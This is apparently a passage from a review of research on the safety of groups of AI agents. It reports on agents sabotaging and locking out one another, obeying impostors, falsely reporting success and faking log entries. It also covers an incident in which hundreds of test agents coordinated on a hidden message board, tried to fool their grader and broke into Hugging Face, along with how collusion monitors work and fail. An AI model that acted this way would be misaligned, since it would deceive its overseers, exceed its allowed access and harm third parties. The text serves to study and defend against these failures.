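Huang and colleagues compared three structures, each represented by two existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average scores fell by 23.7 points out of 100 when agents passed work along a line, by 10.5 when they talked as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchies. Hierarchies plausibly lost the least because the agent at the top sees several versions of the answer and can reject a bad one.

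The advantage of hierarchies may depend on a trustworthy agent at the top. In this comparison, the faulty agent was always a debater or solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. In two of the other teams, Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent that handed out work did slightly more damage than one that carried it out. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) similarly points out that groups that vote on a leader's proposal must start again whenever the leader is faulty, so several faulty leaders in a row cause long delays. It proposes replacing the leader with several evaluators and combining their scores in a way that limits the effect of outliers.

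Larger groups do better in some tests and worse in others. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that resilience to random agent failures increased with the number of agents and links. But in Berdoz and colleagues' game without saboteurs, valid agreement fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. These results are compatible because extra agents provide backups when a task needs one good answer, but add potential holdouts when it needs unanimity.

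The rule for combining answers can matter more than the topology. Lee and colleagues tested three topologies, all connected well enough that discarding three neighbours' answers would not split the group. On the mathematics test with weaker agents, the majority of honest agents was right 73% to 75% of the time when agents judged answers themselves, but only 47% to 50% when they relied on self-reported confidence.

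### An informant that lies

Anthropic tested whether an agent can work out whom to distrust. In each run, the agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a set rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. The informants' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic didn't warn the agent that any informant might be unreliable.

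Two simple policies served as baselines. One trusted everyone and averaged all the reports. The other ignored an informant as soon as contradictions with two others exposed it as the liar. If the first policy made the right decision 60% of the time and the second 90%, a model that was right 75% of the time would have closed half the gap.

Newer models performed better. In the route-choosing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the informant lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

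Scripting the liar makes the comparison between models fair, but it also makes the liar easier to catch. A real deceiver might stay honest until an important decision, or lie only about facts that no one else can check. Even the better baseline policy would fail against lies that nobody contradicts.

### Agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic's translation experiment, which gave three copies of one model conflicting target languages, shows how a clash of goals develops. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic sorted 120 runs per model into four types of outcome:

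- force, where one agent locked the others out
- passivity, where all but one agent gave up
- truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement

Agents on every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. They disabled accounts, repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

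The final outcome can hide this behaviour. Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended in a truce after an agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. The 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 therefore includes some of these runs. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, and that Mythos-class models often did so before resolving the conflict. Researchers should record the most harmful action in each run and when it happened, as well as how the run ended.

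A truce may not give the users what they wanted either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In many other runs that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. That seems better, because the agents could not know which language the program's owners would prefer.

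A model that makes peace with its own copies might behave differently towards a more aggressive one, or simply lose to it.

### Two weeks of live attacks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in much less controlled conditions. Six agents ran continuously on separate virtual machines, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands and edit their own instructions. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

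Agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal an identification number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. When an impostor used an owner's name in an existing channel, the agent recognised the impostor, but it believed the same impostor in a new private channel and deleted its own memory files. This breaks Lamport and colleagues' assumption that the receiver of a message knows who sent it.

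Some agents also reported success when they had failed. To protect a stranger's secret, one agent disabled its own email software and said the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server.

Agents spread both problems and caution through contact with each other. One agent adopted a rulebook that an outsider could edit, followed harmful rules that the outsider added later, and shared the rulebook with another agent without being asked. Two agents instructed to reply to each other kept talking for at least nine days. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them, and the second agent became more careful.

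The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates or record every unsuccessful attempt to cause a failure. Several researchers tried unsuccessfully to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Many of the failures, such as leaking an email, need only one agent, and the study had no comparison that could show what having a group of agents added.

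Case studies like these are most useful for finding hypotheses. For example, a researcher could test the impersonation failure by sending the same message 30 times in an existing channel and 30 times in a new one.

### Searching for the worst case

Human testers find only the failures they have the time and imagination to look for. Automated search instead looks for the behaviour that most effectively causes failure.

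Early tests of this kind used game-playing agents. Gleave and others (2020) froze trained agents in simulated contests such as wrestling, then trained opponents solely to beat them. Some of these opponents, known as adversarial policies, won by moving in strange ways that confused the other player rather than by playing well. A later adversarial policy usually beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. The agents' high average performance did not protect them from opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses.

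Training an opponent in this way takes a huge number of games, which would require a great deal of computation with groups of language models. Many current methods instead use a language model as the attacker, which proposes an attack, reads the target's response and revises the attack. *SIRAJ* (2025) trains a model to do this against single agents. In one example, the target recognised a suspicious email in the first round, but the attacker succeeded in the second. Other methods need access to a model's weights because they use its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.

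Searching for weaknesses in a group of agents takes more work than searching for them in a single agent, because the attacker must also choose which agent to target and when, and must run the whole system for every attempt. Researchers may therefore test each attack only a few times and report the best one, which exaggerates its success. Suppose 100 attacks each work 5% of the time, and a researcher tries each one ten times. The chance that at least one appears to work 30% of the time or more is 69%. The researcher should rerun the best attacks and report only the results of the new runs.

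A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a system is safe, since a stronger attacker or a longer search might succeed. When a search finds failures, developers can fix them and keep them as tests for later versions.

### When suspicion backfires

Making agents more suspicious is an obvious defence, but it may also lead them to reject honest agents. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, groups of Qwen3-14B agents with no saboteurs reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the prompt said every agent was honest, and in 59.1% when it warned of possible saboteurs. Part of the gap may come from the reassurance in the first prompt rather than the warning in the second.

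Two of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study showed the same problem. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents refused to believe it and rejected offers of other proof. They were right, but they confirmed their view by asking whoever was using the supposedly stolen account, so an owner who had really lost access could not have convinced them.

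Filters that remove outliers can also remove correct minority answers. Suppose five agents estimate the cost of a repair at 10, 11, 11, 12 and 40, and only the agent that estimated 40 has inspected the damage. A filter that drops the highest and lowest values would discard the best-informed estimate.

Agents do well on Anthropic's hidden-profile test by listening to a lone dissenter, and on its lying-informant test by ignoring an unreliable source. Making agents more or less trusting in general would therefore improve their results on one test and worsen them on the other.

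Researchers can test whether agents have better judgement or are just more suspicious by sending them true and false messages that are otherwise similar and counting how many of each they accept. Suppose agents accept 90% of true messages and 50% of false ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 60% and 20%. The agents are now harder to fool, but the gap is still 40 points, so they are no better at telling true messages from false ones. Giving them something to check, such as an original document or a sender's permanent user ID, could help them reject more false messages without rejecting more true ones.

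## Monitoring deployed groups and investigating incidents

In a laboratory, the researcher chooses the agents, controls their environment and can record everything they write. After deployment, unknown agents may join the group, different companies may own the agents, and each company may have only some of the logs.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace, and none can control the whole system alone. An open environment, such as the public internet, has no central authority, and an agent may deal with others whose owners it can't identify.

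Harm can also escape notice even when one company has all the logs. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split an espionage campaign into sub-tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single sub-task revealed the campaign's purpose.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | Methods that become possible | Who usually has it |
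|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Profit and regret measures, failure rates, alarms for unusual use of resources | The operator, and outsiders if the outcomes are public |
| Messages and action logs | Reading for signs of collusion, mapping contacts, tracing errors | Whoever runs the shared platform; otherwise each company for its own agents |
| Activations | Probes and detectors of abnormal internal states | The model's developer, or anyone running a model with public weights |
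| Weights | Editing activations, retraining agents | The same |

Outcomes alone rarely show how the agents produced them, but a company that controls the environment can run experiments to investigate, such as hiding a price list from the sellers for a day. The private reasoning a model writes before it acts is a source of evidence between messages and activations. Developers can usually read all of it, but their customers often can't.

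When the agents in a group have several owners, each owner has uneven access to them. A company might have activations for its own two agents, messages from three others and nothing else. It can't use methods that compare every agent's probe score, so it has to combine weaker evidence, ideally over many rounds.

### Adding up evidence over time

The result of a single check is often too weak to act on. For example, the probes caught only 38% of collusive runs on new tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Repeating an ordinary test every round doesn't solve this, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the rounds are independent, a harmless group has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within 14 rounds.

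Rose and colleagues propose a running product instead. In each round, the monitor calculates an evidence value, E, which can't be negative and must average at most 1 when nothing is wrong, given everything that happened before. The total evidence after t rounds is

W_t = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t.

The alarm sounds when W reaches 1/α, which limits false alarms to a share α. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. If the first three rounds give values of 2, 3 and 4, their running product W is 2, then 6, then 24, so the alarm sounds in the third round.

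The limit holds however often the operator checks the product. Suppose the monitor stops as soon as the product reaches 20. In harmless groups, the final product still averages at most 1. If more than 5% of those groups reached 20, they alone would raise the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible.

One way to get evidence values is to divide the probability of an observation under collusion by its probability when the group is harmless. Suppose a detector flags 40% of collusive rounds and 10% of harmless ones. A flag is worth 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and a round without a flag is worth 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. In a harmless group, these values average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, as required. In a colluding group, the alarm would go off after about 12 rounds on average.

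The monitor can also start from p-values. Rose and colleagues use the conversion

E = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²),

which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 4.5, 0.05 into 1.8 and 0.5 into 0.64. A group that scored 0.05 every round would set off the alarm in the sixth. This is slower than an ordinary test with the number of rounds fixed in advance, but the operator can stop a run as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

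The rounds don't have to be independent, but each value must average no more than 1 given the earlier ones, and this condition is easy to break. A harmless discussion of confidential data can break it by raising the scores for several rounds in a row. A likelihood ratio for the most suspicious pair of agents also breaks it, because the pair is chosen after the scores are known.

The 5% limit also applies to each group separately, so an operator watching 1,000 harmless groups could expect up to 50 false alarms. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 1,000.

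A low product doesn't show that a group isn't colluding. Rose and colleagues include a lower limit at which monitoring stops, but its guarantee requires knowing how the scores behave under collusion. Agents may also start colluding late. After 20 harmless rounds with two flags, the product in the example above is about 0.01, and collusion would have to raise it almost 2,000-fold to trigger an alarm. Methods designed to detect a change partway through a run are better at catching late collusion. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests of sequential detection to later work, so we don't yet know how long it would take to detect real collusion.

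### Resetting the threshold for each task

These calculations depend on knowing how often the detector flags harmless work, which changes with the task. If it flags 30% of harmless rounds in a new task instead of 10%, the evidence values average 1.67, and almost every harmless group will eventually set off the alarm, typically within a few dozen rounds. Single-check probes have the same weakness, as Mohsin and Rahman found when they moved one between tasks.

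The operator can fix this by scoring harmless runs of the new task, choosing a threshold that only the permitted share of them exceed, and checking it on further harmless runs. The operator should repeat this whenever the model, prompt or tools change. If the monitor uses a running product of evidence values, the operator has to recalculate the values themselves, because raising the alarm level would only delay the false alarms.

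Live traffic may already contain harmful behaviour. OpenAI's agents were exchanging unauthorised notes in May 2026, so a monitor calibrated on that month's logs could have treated the notes as normal. It is safer to calibrate on runs that people have checked, or on runs in a closed environment where the agents can't reach each other.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Most of those involved in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

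Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in a shared software store. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

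Many of the agents had impossible tasks, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers that would earn a pass. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers reached in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

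Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents developed rules for holds and vetoes, but these didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also began to sign messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the other agents.

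The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents' motive was to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues' analysis suggests that this motive was secondary. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60 mainly sought information about the grader, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

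OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. According to its technical report, an agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and an internal team noticed activity on a message board around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity knocked out the software store on July 4. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaw it had found, and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents had a new board the next day.

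The monitoring had therefore raised alarms before the attack, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. An alert about a group needs to reach someone who can stop the whole group and who will treat unexpected contact between agents as a reason to do so.

OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It says the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident, and Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

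### What evidence the investigators had

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

The investigators first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample couldn't show what the less involved agents did. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which the investigators already had. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

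The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked actions in the log. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler fakes. Monitors should therefore rely on logs that agents can't alter.

The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two datasets. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent had described a malicious change as harmless. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed it. Repeating the key classifications with a model from another developer would be a useful check.

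OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the account. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to allow future investigations influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

### Did the agents influence each other?

The agents made each other more capable. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted a reproduction of it, after which hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

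It is harder to tell whether the group made its members more willing to misbehave. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Another, asked to sacrifice its own task, reasoned that "We should obey collective." But of the 100 agents that joined at the peak, the analysis found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while only 21 wanted to help peers and 25 had a direct assignment. Most may have joined because they saw an opportunity, with little need for persuasion.

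The 90% figure can't settle this because every agent in the dataset had used the board, so there was no matched group without a board for comparison. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Agents sometimes restrained each other too. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. An obvious way to report problems might make agents more likely to do so in a similar incident, but it would not have been enough for those that thought reporting wasn't their job.

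Anderson describes similar behavior by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on the tests in August 2026. The model pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. Both incidents show that a test of isolated agents can become an unplanned group experiment if the agents can write to any shared resource.

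### Testing groups before release

Developers publish few tests of groups of agents. Anderson found two examples in system cards: the business contest Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests. Neither would show whether thousands of agents might start to organise themselves.

Even a simple contest can reveal a problem with training. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents and run businesses. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had tested only the model's resistance to manipulation, the training might have looked like a success.

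Developers could start by giving several copies of an agent separate tasks, some of them impossible, in an environment with a shared resource. They would then record whether the copies contact each other, whether they abandon their own tasks for the group's, and whether any of them tells a human.

### Cost, privacy and divided responsibility

Close monitoring is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and no operator could spend that much on every run. Operators could instead screen all runs with cheap checks, such as probes or counts of unexpected contacts, and have a strong model or a person read only the flagged ones. METR similarly wants companies to log all incidents of this kind but investigate only the most serious in depth.

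Privacy is a harder problem, because agents' messages can contain customers' personal data and companies' secrets. Pooling logs would help detect harm that spans several companies, but it would also expose that information to more people, possibly including competitors. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let even the investigators it had invited publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

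Companies might reduce the conflict by sharing evidence values instead of logs. Each company could calculate a value for its own agents every round and send only that value to a common monitor. The monitor can then use the average of these values in place of E in the running product, even if they are correlated. But a company could report falsely low values, and a plan split into harmless-looking parts might not raise any company's value.

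The Hugging Face incident shows how divided responsibility left each company with part of the explanation. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. It took until July 20, and a separate alert, for OpenAI to find credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's software store. The agents had also used accounts and computers belonging to customers of two other services.

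Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to identify which kind of governance applies to its system, decide whether to deploy at all, choose controls that suit that setting, and keep reviewing them. They also want it to recognise which risks it can't control alone. For policymakers, they identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but they make no policy recommendations. They leave open who should pay for shared monitoring and who may order another company's agents to stop. Companies that share an environment can settle both questions by contract before deploying, but on the open internet there may be nobody to sign a contract with.
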